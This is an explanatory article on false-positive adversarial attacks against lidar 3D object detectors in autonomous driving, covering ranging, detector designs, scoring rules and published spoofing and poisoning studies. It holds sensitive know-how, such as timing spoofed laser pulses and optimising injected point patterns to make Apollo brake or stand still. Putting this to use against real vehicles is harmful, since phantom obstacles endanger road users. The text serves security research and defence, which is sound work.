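# False-positive adversarial attacks on 3D object detection in autonomous driving

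## How a self-driving car detects objects with lidar

A self-driving car needs a continuously updated list of the objects around it, with the position and size of each and a label such as "car" or "pedestrian". Producing that list from sensor data is called 3D object detection, and the model that does it is called a detector. A false-positive adversarial attack is a deliberate manipulation that makes the detector report an object that does not exist, called a phantom object, which may cause the car to brake or swerve unnecessarily. Many 3D detectors use data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing how long its laser pulses take to return.

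### From one laser pulse to a 3D point

The lidar fires a pulse of infrared light, some nanoseconds long, in a known direction. The pulse hits a surface and scatters, and a small part of the light comes back to a photodetector in the sensor. Electronics time the round trip, and the distance follows:

R = c · τ / 2

Here c is the speed of light (about 300 million metres per second) and τ is the time between emission and return. The formula divides by two because the light covers the distance twice. An echo that arrives after 200 nanoseconds comes from a surface 300,000,000 × 0.0000002 / 2 = 30 metres away. A timing error of one nanosecond moves the point by 15 centimetres.

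*Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (Guo, 2025) describes the mainstream way to detect an echo. A circuit compares the photodetector's signal with a fixed voltage, and a timer records when the signal crosses it. Guo's analysis sets this threshold at five times the background noise, which comes mostly from sunlight, so the chance that noise alone triggers the timer in any one comparison is below 3 in 10 million. The threshold protects well against sunlight, but by itself it does not distinguish the sensor's own light from another device's. Pulsed lidars are open to interference from other devices, which is why an attacker can inject false returns.

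Pulsed ranging is the most popular method, according to Guo. One alternative is frequency-modulated lidar, which emits a continuous beam whose frequency keeps changing and compares the echo with a reference copy of the outgoing light. Li and Ibanez-Guzman (2020), in *Lidar for Autonomous Driving*, explain that this measures distance and speed together and reduces interference from sunlight and other lasers, but the laser must meet stricter requirements.

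Distance alone does not fix a position. The scanning mechanism supplies the two missing numbers, the horizontal angle θ and the vertical angle φ of the beam, and the conversion (given here as in *PRI-Net* (2026), a paper on locating drones) is plain trigonometry:

x = R cos φ cos θ, y = R cos φ sin θ, z = R sin φ

If an echo comes from 30 metres away and the beam pointed 10 degrees to the left and 2 degrees below the horizontal, the point lies 29.5 metres ahead, 5.2 metres to the left and 1.0 metre below the sensor. The lidar usually also stores how strong the echo was.

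### Point clouds and their shadows

All the points from one scan form a point cloud. For example, Degenstein, Spengler and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density*, used a roof-mounted lidar with 128 vertically stacked channels, a range of 250 metres and an output of about 4.6 million points per second. The channels are unevenly spaced, with 104 of them in a band roughly 10 degrees high around the horizon, where distant road users appear.

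Even so, distant objects get few points. The beams leave the sensor at fixed angles and spread apart as they travel. Two beams separated by a tenth of a degree are 3.5 centimetres apart at 20 metres and 14 centimetres apart at 80 metres. Since the beams spread both vertically and horizontally, the density of points falls with the square of the distance. *MR-LiDAR* (Cui, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calculates from its own measurements of the beam angles that a roadside lidar with 80 beams puts 43 beams across a passenger car at 20 metres, 21 at 40 metres and 10 at 80 metres.

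The same group required at least 40 points in a cluster for a person to draw a box around it, because with fewer they could not reliably determine the target's extent and orientation from a single scan. With a 16-beam lidar, a car fell below this minimum at about 20 metres, while with a 128-beam lidar it stayed above the minimum past 80 metres. Bicycles return fewer points than cars, and one at 20 metres returned about as many as a car at 40 metres.

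To be useful at highway distances, a detector must detect vehicles from far fewer than 40 points. *AevaScenes* (2026), a benchmark recorded with frequency-modulated lidar, includes results for vehicles 200 to 400 metres away that have five to ten points each.

The gaps behind objects in a point cloud also matter for phantom objects. A lidar pulse that stops at a surface returns no information about anything beyond it, so every solid object leaves an empty region behind it, called its shadow. *What You See is What You Get* (Hu, Ziglar et al., 2019) describes lidar data as "2.5D" because a scan records only the front surfaces of a scene, not what they hide.

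The length of the shadow on the ground can be calculated with similar triangles. If the lidar sits 2 metres above a flat road and a box 1 metre high stands with its far edge 10 metres away, the lowest beam that clears the box reaches the road 20 metres from the lidar, so the 10 metres of road behind the box return no points. The shadow is shorter when the sensor is higher. Cui and colleagues measured about 10.0 metres of empty ground behind a car when their roadside lidar was 1.5 metres high, and 4.6 metres when it was 2.5 metres high. If an object is taller than the sensor's mounting height, its shadow on a flat road extends indefinitely.

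Each return also shows that the space between the sensor and the point was empty. Hu and colleagues recover this information by tracing a line from the sensor to each point through a 3D grid. They mark cells along the line as free, the cell at its end as occupied, and cells that no line reaches as unknown. Most software skips this calculation. *SSC-Priors* (2026) notes that lidar processing commonly treats the points as an unordered set and discards the sensor geometry. The shadow behind an object still appears in the data as an absence of points, but a detector's usual input does not distinguish empty space from space that no beam reached.

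### How a detector turns points into boxes

A detector outputs a set of boxes. The survey *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2022) represents each box by the three coordinates of its centre, its length, width and height, its heading angle on the ground plane, and its class. Detectors differ mainly in how they process the lidar points before predicting boxes. One large family first sorts the points into a grid, and another works on the points directly.

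PointPillars (Lang, Vora et al., 2018) is an example of the grid approach. It divides the ground into 16-centimetre squares, each the base of a vertical column, or pillar. About 97% of the pillars contain no points, and the detector skips them. For each remaining pillar, a small neural network computes 64 numbers from every point and keeps the highest value of each number across all the points in the pillar. The resulting lists of numbers, arranged by pillar position, form something like a picture of the scene from above, with 64 channels instead of three colours. An ordinary image-recognition network can then process this picture. It starts from template boxes of typical car size (3.9 metres long, 1.6 wide and 1.5 high), laid over the whole picture in two orientations. For each template, it computes a score and corrections to the position, size and heading.

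A voxel-based detector also cuts the columns horizontally, into small 3D cells called voxels. This preserves more of an object's vertical structure but takes more computation. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) rates pillars as the better balance between speed and accuracy. *PALIN* (2026) mentions designs developed since 2018, including CenterPoint, which locates the centres of objects in the view from above, and VoxelNeXt, which computes only on occupied voxels and doesn't need a complete top-down picture.

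PointRCNN, by Shi, Wang and Li (2018), is a point-based detector, so it works on the points themselves rather than on a grid. A network classifies every point as foreground (part of a car, say) or background, and for each foreground point it predicts a box around the object the point seems to belong to. Many of these boxes overlap, so the detector keeps the best hundred or so. In a second stage, it gathers the points inside a slightly enlarged version of each box and uses them to correct the box and compute its final score.

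Point-based detectors keep the exact position of each point, which a voxel grid only approximates. But they are slower, because selecting and grouping the points takes a long time. According to *PointLAM* (2026), voxel-based methods have become a mainstream approach. Hybrid detectors find candidate boxes with voxels and refine them with points.

An attacker who wants to add a phantom object faces a somewhat different problem with each of the two families. In a pillar or voxel detector, a false point affects the result only through the summary of the cell it falls in. In PointRCNN, a false point proposes its own box if the network, given the point's neighbours, classifies it as foreground.

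### Confidence scores and overlap

Every box has a confidence score, normally between 0 and 1. Training raises the score for boxes that fit a labelled object and lowers it for boxes that do not, so the score is best understood as a measure of how closely the points resemble the objects in the training data, rather than of whether anything solid is there.

The driving system then drops every box that scores below a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it passes a box that scores 0.62 to the next stage and drops one that scores 0.41. Lowering the threshold keeps more faint but real objects, such as the distant car with seven points, but also lets in more false positives. Raising it does the reverse. A phantom object only has to score above the threshold, which the designers set with real objects in mind.

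Researchers check whether a box is right by comparing it with boxes that people have drawn around the real objects. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the volume shared by two boxes divided by the volume they cover together. Suppose a real car fills a box 4 metres long, 2 wide and 1.5 high, or 12 cubic metres, and the detector reports a box of the same size and heading but 1 metre too far forward. The boxes share 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 9 cubic metres. Together they cover 12 + 12 − 9 = 15 cubic metres, so the IoU is 9/15 = 0.6. With an error of 2 metres, the shared volume falls to 6 cubic metres, the combined volume rises to 18, and the IoU is 0.33.

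If a match requires an IoU of at least 0.5, the first box is a correct detection. The second is a false positive, and if no other box matches the car, the car is also a false negative, even though the detector responded to it. So some false positives are misplaced boxes for real objects rather than boxes where there is no object. Position errors reduce IoU more for small objects. A pedestrian's box may be only 0.6 metres wide, and a sideways error of 0.3 metres reduces its IoU to 0.33.

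Benchmarks use different rules for matching boxes. Mao and colleagues report that KITTI, an early and widely used driving dataset, uses IoU, whereas the larger nuScenes dataset uses the distance between the centres of the boxes. Some definitions also use the confidence score. In *Navigating Threats*, a survey of physical attacks on lidar, Guesmi and Shafique (2024) count a proposed box as positive only if both its IoU with a real object and its confidence exceed set thresholds. An attack's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

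The detector also uses IoU to remove duplicate boxes. Several templates or points usually produce boxes for the same object, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes others whose IoU with it exceeds a limit. PointPillars sets this limit at 0.5, with overlap measured from above.

### From a box to the brakes

Detection is the first of several linked steps. Suppose a car is driving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and its detector reports a stationary vehicle 30 metres ahead in its lane.

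Tracking links the boxes from successive scans. If the next scan, a tenth of a second later, shows a similar box at 28.5 metres, the tracker treats the two as one object, subtracts the car's own motion and calculates a speed of zero. A pulsed lidar does not measure speed directly, so the tracker estimates it from several consecutive scans. Trackers also tend to filter out brief detections.

The prediction stage estimates where each tracked object will be over the next few seconds. A stationary vehicle will most likely stay where it is, but a pedestrian at the kerb could plausibly take several paths, some of them into the road. Prediction therefore depends on the class the detector assigns to a box as well as the box's position.

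The planner chooses a path and a speed using these forecasts, the map, and the car's own position, which a separate localization module supplies. The vehicle in the example is two seconds away. The planner can stop the car, which takes a steady deceleration of at least 3.75 metres per second squared, or look for a free lane and go around the vehicle.

Control turns the chosen path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. It is designed to follow the path accurately and smoothly, not to check whether a detected obstacle exists.

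In this modular design, the later stages work from the list of boxes, so they treat a phantom object that survives tracking much like a real one. Common benchmark scores reflect little of these consequences. Mao and colleagues point out that average precision, the usual summary of a detector's accuracy, penalises an error close to the car about as much as one far away, although the close one is much more dangerous. Some newer metrics measure how much a detection error changes the planned path, but they rely on a planner that makes its own mistakes.

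### Adversarial attacks and what the attacker knows

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's input that causes the model to make an error. The idea comes from image recognition, where researchers found that alterations too slight for a person to notice could make a network mislabel a picture. Guesmi and Shafique give the version for point clouds. The attacker shifts each point of an object by a small amount and searches for the shifts that minimise a sum of two terms:

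L = L_adv + λ · L_per

The first term is low when the detector makes the intended error, which for a false-positive attack means giving a high score to a box where there is no object. The second term is low when the points have barely moved, and λ sets the balance between the two.

On a real road, the attacker usually cannot edit the point cloud data directly. The attacker has to change it physically, through the light that reaches the sensor or through objects in the scene, which rules out many point clouds that would work well in a purely digital attack. For example, each laser beam has a fixed direction, so a false point can appear only along the path of a beam.

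Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the detector. A white-box attack uses the detector's architecture and the numerical weights it acquired in training. With these, the attacker can calculate how a small movement of each point would change a box's score and improve the attack step by step. A black-box attacker, who lacks this information, might feed inputs to the detector and observe its outputs, develop the attack on a different detector and hope it also works on the target, or imitate the points that a real car would return. Both terms refer only to knowledge of the detector, so a black-box attacker may still know a great deal about the lidar, including the pattern and timing of its scan.

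## Classifying attacks by the error they cause

*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks on 3D detectors by the error they cause. It lists false-positive attacks, which create phantom objects, and false-negative attacks, which hide real objects from the detector. White-box and black-box attacks can each aim for either error, since attackers with the same knowledge of a detector may want to make the car stop for nothing or keep it from stopping when it should.

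Applying this division takes care, because whether a box is "false" depends on the rule used to match boxes with real objects.

### Exact definitions

For each scan, a matching rule pairs the reported boxes whose confidence exceeds the threshold with the real objects in the scan. A box and an object can be paired if they have the same class and lie close enough together, and each object can have only one box. A false positive is a reported box left unpaired, and a false negative is a real object left unpaired.

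Detectors make both errors even without an attack, so the definition of an attack must require that it caused the error. A false-positive attack succeeds if the detector reports a box where no real object stands and would not have reported it in the same scene without the attack. A hiding attack succeeds if the detector misses a real object that it would otherwise have reported.

A benchmark's count of false positives includes more than phantom objects. If a detector puts a second box on a real car, the benchmark counts the extra box as a false positive because the car is already matched to the first one, but the planner may have nothing new to avoid. Guesmi and Shafique include such redundant boxes in the goal of a false-positive attack.

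### One frame sorted by hand

Suppose a scan contains three real cars, A, B and C, each 4 metres long, 2 wide and 1.5 high. The detector reports four boxes of this size, with the correct heading and scores above the threshold. A match requires an IoU of at least 0.5.

| Reported box | Where it lies | Highest IoU with a real car | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 0.4 m too far forward on car A | 0.82 | Correct |
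| Box 2 | 1 m too far forward on car B | 0.60 | Correct |
| Box 3 | 0.2 m too far left on car C | 0.82 | Correct |
| Box 4 | In an empty lane | 0 | False positive |

The frame has three correct detections, one false positive and no false negatives. If an attack caused box 4, it is a phantom object.

If box 2 shifts forward by another half metre, its IoU with car B falls to 0.45. Box 2 becomes a false positive and car B becomes a false negative. The frame now has two correct detections, one false negative and two false positives, twice as many false positives as before, although the detector still reports four boxes and responds to all three cars.

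Changing the matching rule can also change whether a box counts as a false positive, even if no box moves. Box 2 fails in its original position if a match requires an IoU of 0.7, but it passes in both positions if the two centres only have to lie within 2 metres of each other. Box 4 is a false positive under all of these rules.

### Misplacement and misclassification

The shifted box is an example of misplacement, in which the detector responds to a real object but reports it in the wrong position. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) calls this a translation outcome and argues that false positives and false negatives alone do not capture it, because some sensor fusion systems first find an object in the camera image and then look for one matching 3D box. If false lidar points cause the system to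 put that box in the wrong place, it has no second box for the real object, so the false positive necessarily comes with a false negative.

In misclassification, the other mixed error, the detector reports a real object in roughly the right place but with the wrong class. Benchmarks usually score each class separately, so a cyclist reported as a car counts as a false negative for cyclists and a false positive for cars.

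Misplacement and misclassification therefore each add one false positive and one false negative to the totals, as does an attack that hides one car and creates an unrelated phantom elsewhere. Researchers can tell these three events apart only by checking the positions and classes of individual boxes, which they seldom do. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* criticises earlier robustness studies for relying almost entirely on average precision and neglecting errors in position and size.

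### How the success rule changes the result

An attack study needs a rule for deciding whether the intended error occurred. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated attacks on recorded lidar data, counts a phantom as successful only if the detector reports a box that has an IoU of at least 0.7 with the intended one. For a car 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, the reported box can be off by at most about 0.7 metres lengthwise or 0.35 metres sideways, even if its size and heading are exactly right.

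A phantom reported 1 metre out of place fails this test, but a planner would have much the same reason to brake for it. For hiding attacks, Zhang and colleagues count a real object as hidden if no reported box reaches an IoU of 0.7 with it. A real car reported 1 metre out of place then counts as hidden, although the planner still receives a detection near it. The strict threshold therefore makes phantom attacks look weaker and hiding attacks look stronger when their success rates are compared.

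Wang and colleagues, who tested printed posters laid on the road against camera-based detectors, chose a looser rule. They accept any reported box whose centre lies within a set distance of the poster's centre, whatever its size and heading, because a car may react dangerously to any false obstacle near the poster. They give results for four distances. Against one version of a detector called BEVDet, the same posters had these success rates:

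| Maximum distance from the poster's centre | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 62.6% |
| 1.5 m | 55.6% |
| 1.0 m | 42.7% |
| 0.5 m | 23.3% |

The attack appears nearly three times as effective in the top row as in the bottom row. Both figures are correct, but the looser criterion better indicates whether the car might brake, and the stricter one better indicates whether the attacker can control where the phantom appears.

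Some studies use the term "attack success rate" for a different quantity altogether. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, define it as the relative fall in average precision:

ASR = (p_o − p_a) / p_o

Here p_o is the detector's average precision without the attack and p_a is its average precision with it, both at an IoU threshold of 0.7. If the precision falls from 80% to 60%, the success rate is 25%, which is the relative drop in precision and not the share of attempts that succeeded.

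Cheng and colleagues' measure is reasonable for their attack, which tries to disrupt the detection of real cars, but it would be a poor choice for phantoms. Average precision pools all the real objects in a dataset, and one extra box per scan hardly changes it. In ATLAS, one detector's average precision fell only from 74.4 to 74.1 in a test where it reported 54% of the phantoms. Their formula would give that attack a success rate of 0.4%.

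Reported success rates also depend on whether researchers count attempts or targets. Hallyburton and colleagues call a real car "attackable" if at least one tested combination of point count and placement distance produces a false positive near the injected points. By this measure, nearly all cars between 15 and 40 metres away were attackable, but an attacker who gets only one try should expect a lower success rate.

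### Why a success rate needs a baseline

Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts, and in 30 of them the detector reports a box near the chosen spot. If it also reports a box there in 12 of the same scenes without the attack, the attack caused at most 18 of the 30.

This problem arose in the tests by Hallyburton and colleagues. They injected false lidar points without matching them to anything in the camera image, and most of the fusion detectors resisted, with attack success rates generally below 5%. A detector called EPNET appeared much more vulnerable, but Hallyburton and colleagues think this is because nearly 40% of its detections were false positives even on unaltered data.

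Hiding attacks need the same correction. A detector may miss a distant car even without an attack, and counting that car as hidden would inflate the success rate. Hallyburton and colleagues therefore excluded every car that the detector missed before the attack.

A no-attack baseline shows whether the manipulation had any effect, but researchers need further comparisons to find out why it worked. Wang and colleagues compared their optimised poster with three baselines, using the 2-metre rule and the same version of BEVDet. With no poster, they recorded a "success" in 1.5% of cases, which they attribute to real objects near the chosen spots. A poster with a random pattern succeeded in 8.0% of cases, a flat picture of a real vehicle in 30.4%, and the optimised poster in 62.6%. Against another detector, BEVDet4D, the picture of a vehicle reached 45.1% and the optimised poster 49.1%, so most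 of the optimised poster's success against that detector didn't depend on the optimisation.

The confidence threshold has to be the same in every comparison and should be realistic. Wang and colleagues count boxes with scores above 0.1, many of which a driving system with a threshold of 0.5 would discard.

### The error and the method are separate

Classifying an attack by the error it causes does not specify how the attacker caused that error. The attacker may inject or remove points, place an object in the scene, or poison the detector's training data by slipping in altered examples. In *MIRAGE*, Parsons and Li (2026) poisoned training data in simulation so that a particular cluster of points later caused errors in the trained detector.

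Each of these methods can produce more than one kind of error. Injected points can create phantom objects, but Hallyburton and colleagues found that they can also hide real cars. For every detector they tested except EPNET, about half of the cars 35 metres away disappeared from the output under at least one choice of injected points. Removing points can also cause a detector to report a phantom object. Shadow Hack, an attack published in 2025, does this by using materials on the road to create a gap in the point cloud that resembles an object's shadow.

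| Method | Phantom object | Hidden object | Misplaced or misclassified object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point injection | Points recorded from a real vehicle appear on empty road (Zhang and colleagues) | Points in line with a real car make the detector miss it (Hallyburton and colleagues) | The detector reports the real car at the injected points (Hallyburton and colleagues) |
| Point removal | A gap resembles an object's shadow (Shadow Hack) | Most or all of a vehicle's points disappear (Zhang and colleagues) | A partly erased vehicle may keep a badly fitting box, which counts as hidden under the 0.7 rule (Zhang and colleagues) |
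| Placed object | A poster on the road makes a camera-based detector report a vehicle (Wang and colleagues) | An object on a car's roof hides the car (Cheng and colleagues) | The roof object's shape reduces the overlap between the reported box and the car (Cheng and colleagues) |
| Poisoned training | The detector reports an extra car while the real cyclist remains detected (Parsons and Li) | A pedestrian or cyclist disappears (Parsons and Li) | A pedestrian or cyclist becomes a car (Parsons and Li) |

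The rows overlap somewhat. Shadow Hack could also go under placed objects, since the attacker places a material that causes the missing points.

Surveys more often classify attacks by method. Guesmi and Shafique group them into spoofing (sending false laser signals to the sensor), reflective objects and specially shaped objects. Cheng and colleagues use two groups, spoofing and adversarial objects. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) divides purely digital attacks by whether they shift, remove or add points.

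These schemes are useful to an engineer who wants to protect a sensor, because a defence against false laser pulses may not protect against an adversarial object on the road. They are less useful for predicting what the car will do. The methods are also harder to separate than they look. In their overviews, Wang and colleagues class a 2023 algorithm that creates false obstacles from a few points as a laser injection attack, while Cheng and colleagues class it as an adversarial object. Both groups agree that the error it causes is a false obstacle.

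Some confusion comes from using one name for both the method and the error. Guesmi and Shafique use "object injection" as another name for a false positive and "object removal" as another name for a false negative. These names are clear if "object" refers to the detector's output. But a reader who takes it to mean the points couldn't classify the hidden cars in the tests by Hallyburton and colleagues, where the attacker injected points and cars disappeared from the detector's output.

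### Cases that the two-way division cannot settle

An attack is easy to classify as a false positive when the detector reports a box on an empty road and still detects every real object. Classification is harder when one change produces both false positives and false negatives, and sometimes it depends on the dataset's labels or the detector's threshold. An attacker may also not aim for a particular error. In the digital attack that shifts points in *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, the attacker only wants to disrupt detection and has no target class or location, so the attack can be classified only from its results.

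**A real car reported nearer than it is.** If a stationary car is 30 metres ahead and the detector reports it at 22 metres, the box at 22 metres is a false positive and the car at 30 metres is a false negative. For a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second, the deceleration needed to stop in time rises from 3.75 to about 5.1 metres per second squared. The vehicle will probably brake harder than necessary, which resembles the effect of a phantom attack.

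If the detector reports the same car at 38 metres, the counts are the same but the danger is different. A vehicle braking steadily to stop at 38 metres would still be moving at about 25 km/h when it reached the real car, if nothing corrected the error. This outcome resembles that of a hiding attack, so a study of misplacement should record the direction and size of the shift. The same applies to stereo cameras, which calculate distance from two views and can also report an object too near or too far away.

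Suppose an attacker makes the detector report a large bin on the pavement as a car. If the dataset has no label for bins, this counts only as a false positive. If it does have one, the same physical event counts as a misclassification and also as a false negative for the bin.

This counts as a phantom if the term means that the reported car does not exist, but not if it means that no object is there. A sensor that checks only for solid matter would confirm the detection, because there is a solid object at that position. The false class can still affect the planner, since a parked car, unlike a bin, might pull out. The two-way division does not account for this difference.

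Suppose a car disappears from the left lane and a box appears 12 metres away in the right lane. The detector may have misplaced the car, or the attack may have caused two separate errors. Hallyburton and colleagues have good reason to treat the pair as one misplacement in a fusion system that allows only one 3D box for each object in the camera image. For a detector without this restriction, the final list of boxes is not enough to decide. Researchers could repeat the scene with parts of the manipulation removed and see whether the two errors always occur together. Setting a maximum distance for linking the two boxes is simpler, but any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

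Mirage, the training attack by Parsons and Li, makes a detector report a cyclist as a car more often than it makes the cyclist disappear. Parsons and Li added a cluster of points to cars in 0.5% of the training scans and left all the labels correct, so a person checking the labels would find no mistake. The detector learned to associate the cluster with cars. They then added the cluster to one pedestrian in each of 100 test scans and one cyclist in each of another 100.

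They sorted the results with two measures. The misclassification rate counts cases in which the detector no longer reports the original object and reports a car within 3 metres of the cluster. To avoid giving the attack credit for real traffic, they ignored any reported car that overlapped a real one with an IoU of 0.1 or more. The disappearance rate counts cases in which the original object is gone and no such car appears. These are the results for PointPillars, with a random cluster of the same size as a control:

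| Original object | Cluster | Reported as a car | Disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | Mirage | 83.0% | 15.0% |
| Cyclist | Random | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| Pedestrian | Mirage | 63.0% | 37.0% |
| Pedestrian | Random | 29.0% | 71.0% |

The random cluster also disrupted every detection, so the optimised arrangement of points mainly changed which error occurred. Parsons and Li trained a detector on the random cluster in the same way, so the control does not show how an unpoisoned detector would respond to the same extra points. They ran the whole experiment on recorded data, with one training run for each condition, and left a physical test to future work.

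The attack makes a detector report a car at the position of a real pedestrian or cyclist. Parsons and Li describe this as perceiving a car where none exists, which is true of the class, but most of these results are not phantom objects in the strict sense. A strict phantom is a car that the detector reports in addition to the original pedestrian or cyclist. In their comparison of shapes, a box-shaped cluster produced 27 such cars in the 200 scans, and the spherical cluster produced none.

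The confidence threshold also affects whether a case counts as misclassification or disappearance. The results in the table use a threshold of 0.1. Raising it removes some of the false cars, and because the original object is already missing, those cases change from misclassification to disappearance. Parsons and Li also tested another detector, SECOND, with different attack settings and looser matching rules. When they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5, the average misclassification rate fell from 47.5% to 25.5% for Mirage and from 56.5% to 8.0% for the random cluster, so which attack looked stronger depended on the threshold.

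## Phantom objects made by injecting false lidar returns

In point injection, which researchers also call lidar spoofing, an attacker sends signals that the lidar records as echoes. The resulting false points can make a phantom object appear on an empty road. The technique works on pulsed lidars because a matching pulse from another device causes the same electrical signal in the receiver as the lidar's own returning light.

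### How a false pulse becomes a point

After each pulse, the lidar waits for an echo. The Velodyne VLP-16, a rotating 16-beam lidar that most of these experiments used, waits about 667 nanoseconds, long enough for light to travel to a surface 100 metres away and back. If a strong enough pulse of the right wavelength arrives from another device during this time, the lidar calculates a distance from its arrival time, as it would for a real echo. A pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the lidar fired produces a point 15 metres from the lidar, however far away the attacker is.

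The false point lies along the lidar's beam, even if a roadside device sent the pulse. If a real echo arrives in the same interval, the lidar records the stronger signal, so a false point can also replace a real one.

*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes two earlier experiments. In one, from 2015, Petit and colleagues sent a lidar's own pulses back to it. The attacker's device can't return a pulse before receiving it, so the false points always appear farther away than the device. This makes the method a poor way to stop a car, because the device itself would be the nearer obstacle.

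In 2017, Shin and colleagues created false points closer to the lidar than their own device by predicting when the lidar would fire. If the device is 20 metres from the lidar and the attacker wants a point at 5 metres, the false pulse has to arrive 33 nanoseconds after the lidar fires. The pulse takes 67 nanoseconds to reach the lidar, so it must leave 34 nanoseconds before the lidar fires. This is possible only if the lidar fires in a regular pattern. Older lidars do, so an attacker who has detected one pulse can work out when the next ones will come.

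### Why a few false points are not enough

Shin and colleagues injected about 10 points in a single horizontal line. Cao and colleagues improved the method and injected about 100 points, about 60 of them stable, across all 16 beams of a VLP-16. The points covered only 8 degrees horizontally, which at 7 metres is about 1 metre, or roughly half the width of a car.

They then tested whether these points would produce a phantom object in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. They added the points by computer to lidar scans that Baidu had recorded on real roads. They first used the injected patterns as they were, then placed them in 100 different directions around the car, and finally tried 100 random patterns of 160 points each, 4 to 6 metres away. Apollo didn't report a phantom object in any of these tests.

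The reason is how Apollo turns points into objects. It divides the area around the car into an overhead grid of 512 by 512 cells and summarises the points in each cell with eight numbers, such as their count and average height. From these, a neural network computes each cell's objectness, which is the probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle, and its positiveness, which is the confidence of the detection. Apollo drops cells with an objectness of 0.5 or less, groups the rest into candidate objects, and drops candidates whose average positiveness is 0.1 or less. A nearby car can return as many as a thousand points to a 64-beam lidar. A few dozen points in an arbitrary pattern change the numbers in some cells, but not in a way the network has learned to associate with an obstacle.

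### Choosing the points by optimisation

Cao and colleagues therefore searched for arrangements of the points that would raise these scores. They state the problem as follows:

minimise L_adv(x ⊕ t′; M), where t′ comes from points that the attack can physically produce

Here x is the grid of numbers from the real scan, t′ is the same kind of grid computed from the false points, and M is Apollo's network. The symbol ⊕ stands for merging the two grids, which is more complicated than addition. For example, merging adds a cell's two point counts but keeps only the greater of its two maximum heights.

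The quantity to minimise, L_adv, is a sum over all cells:

L_adv = Σ (1 − positiveness × objectness) × weight

The weight is greatest where the attacker wants the phantom object and decreases with distance from that spot. A cell there with a positiveness of 0.2 and an objectness of 0.3 contributes 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 times its weight. If better-placed points raise the scores to 0.8 and 0.9, the cell contributes only 0.28 times its weight. Minimising the sum makes Apollo more likely to report an object at the chosen spot.

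The search started from a pattern that the researchers had actually injected into a lidar and changed it only as a whole, by rotating it around the sensor, moving it nearer or farther, and scaling its height. This kept the result close to what the equipment could do, but it made the search difficult because the optimiser kept getting stuck in arrangements only slightly better than their neighbours. Starting from many different positions raised the success rate, averaged over attacks with 20, 40 and 60 points, from 18.9% to 43.3%. With 60 points, the success rate was about 75%.

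Cao and colleagues measured these rates on 300 scans, with the phantom object 2 to 8 metres ahead of the car. An attempt succeeded if the phantom's confidence score exceeded Apollo's default threshold, as Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) explain in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. Apollo classified every successful phantom as a vehicle, although the optimisation didn't target a particular class.

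Real points contributed to the phantom objects too. In one case, 20 false points led Apollo to report an obstacle containing 283 points, most of them reflections from the road. The grid keeps little information about height, so Apollo grouped the road surface with the false points above it. Cao and colleagues suggest removing ground points before detection.

Tracking would probably filter out a phantom that appears in only one scan. To test how long their phantoms might last, Cao and colleagues added each successful pattern to the next 15 scans, about 1.5 seconds of driving. Patterns of 60 points still succeeded more than 75% of the time on average.

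This was a white-box attack, and much of it took place on a computer. The injected points came from a stationary 16-beam lidar indoors, while the road scans came from a 64-beam lidar. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate the attack on a road, where the attacker would also have to keep aiming at a moving sensor.

### Braking and standing still in Apollo

Cao and colleagues also tested how Apollo would respond to a phantom object. They fed manipulated scans into Apollo's simulation tool, which replays recorded sensor data and shows the resulting driving decisions.

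In the first scenario, the car was moving at 43 km/h when a phantom vehicle appeared close ahead. Apollo stopped the car within one second. It can overtake obstacles only from a minimum distance, and the phantom was too close.

The one-second stop requires a deceleration of about 12 metres per second squared, which is more than ordinary tyres can usually deliver on dry asphalt. The simulation did not model the car's physics, so the simulated car did exactly what Apollo planned. The test is good evidence about Apollo's decision to brake, but not about how quickly a real car would stop.

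In the second scenario, a phantom vehicle appeared in front of the car while it waited at a red light, and stayed there. When the light turned green, the car didn't move. Apollo can drive around a stationary obstacle, but by default only if it is at least 15 metres away. This scenario would be easier for an attacker in one respect, because they wouldn't have to track a moving lidar. The danger is also different, because the car blocks traffic rather than braking suddenly in front of other vehicles.

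### From 60 points to 16,000

Researchers later injected many more points. PLA-LiDAR, a laser attack from 2023, recorded the points that a lidar receives from a real object and injected the same pattern elsewhere. According to Zhang and colleagues, it could inject up to 4,200 points in any arrangement and caused false detections in PointPillars and SECOND at rates of 51% to 98%. It didn't need to be optimised against the detector because the points already resembled a real object.

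In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) injected more than 6,000 points into a stationary VLP-16 from 2 to 10 metres away. They also produced the shapes of a car, a person and a piece of text. Individual points had an error of about 10 centimetres within a scan, and the whole shape moved back and forth by about 35 centimetres between scans.

Sato and colleagues conclude that an attacker no longer has to exploit a weakness in the detector to create a phantom car close ahead. If the false points match those of a real car, the detector responds correctly to the data it receives. Keeping the detector's weights secret therefore gives little protection on such a lidar. The attack also weakens defences that rely on phantom objects having suspiciously few points.

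In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used radio-frequency signals instead of light. The wiring inside a lidar can act as an unintended antenna, and a suitable signal reaching the circuit behind the photodetector can create an electrical pulse that the lidar registers as an echo. The timing of this pulse sets the distance of the false point, as in a laser attack.

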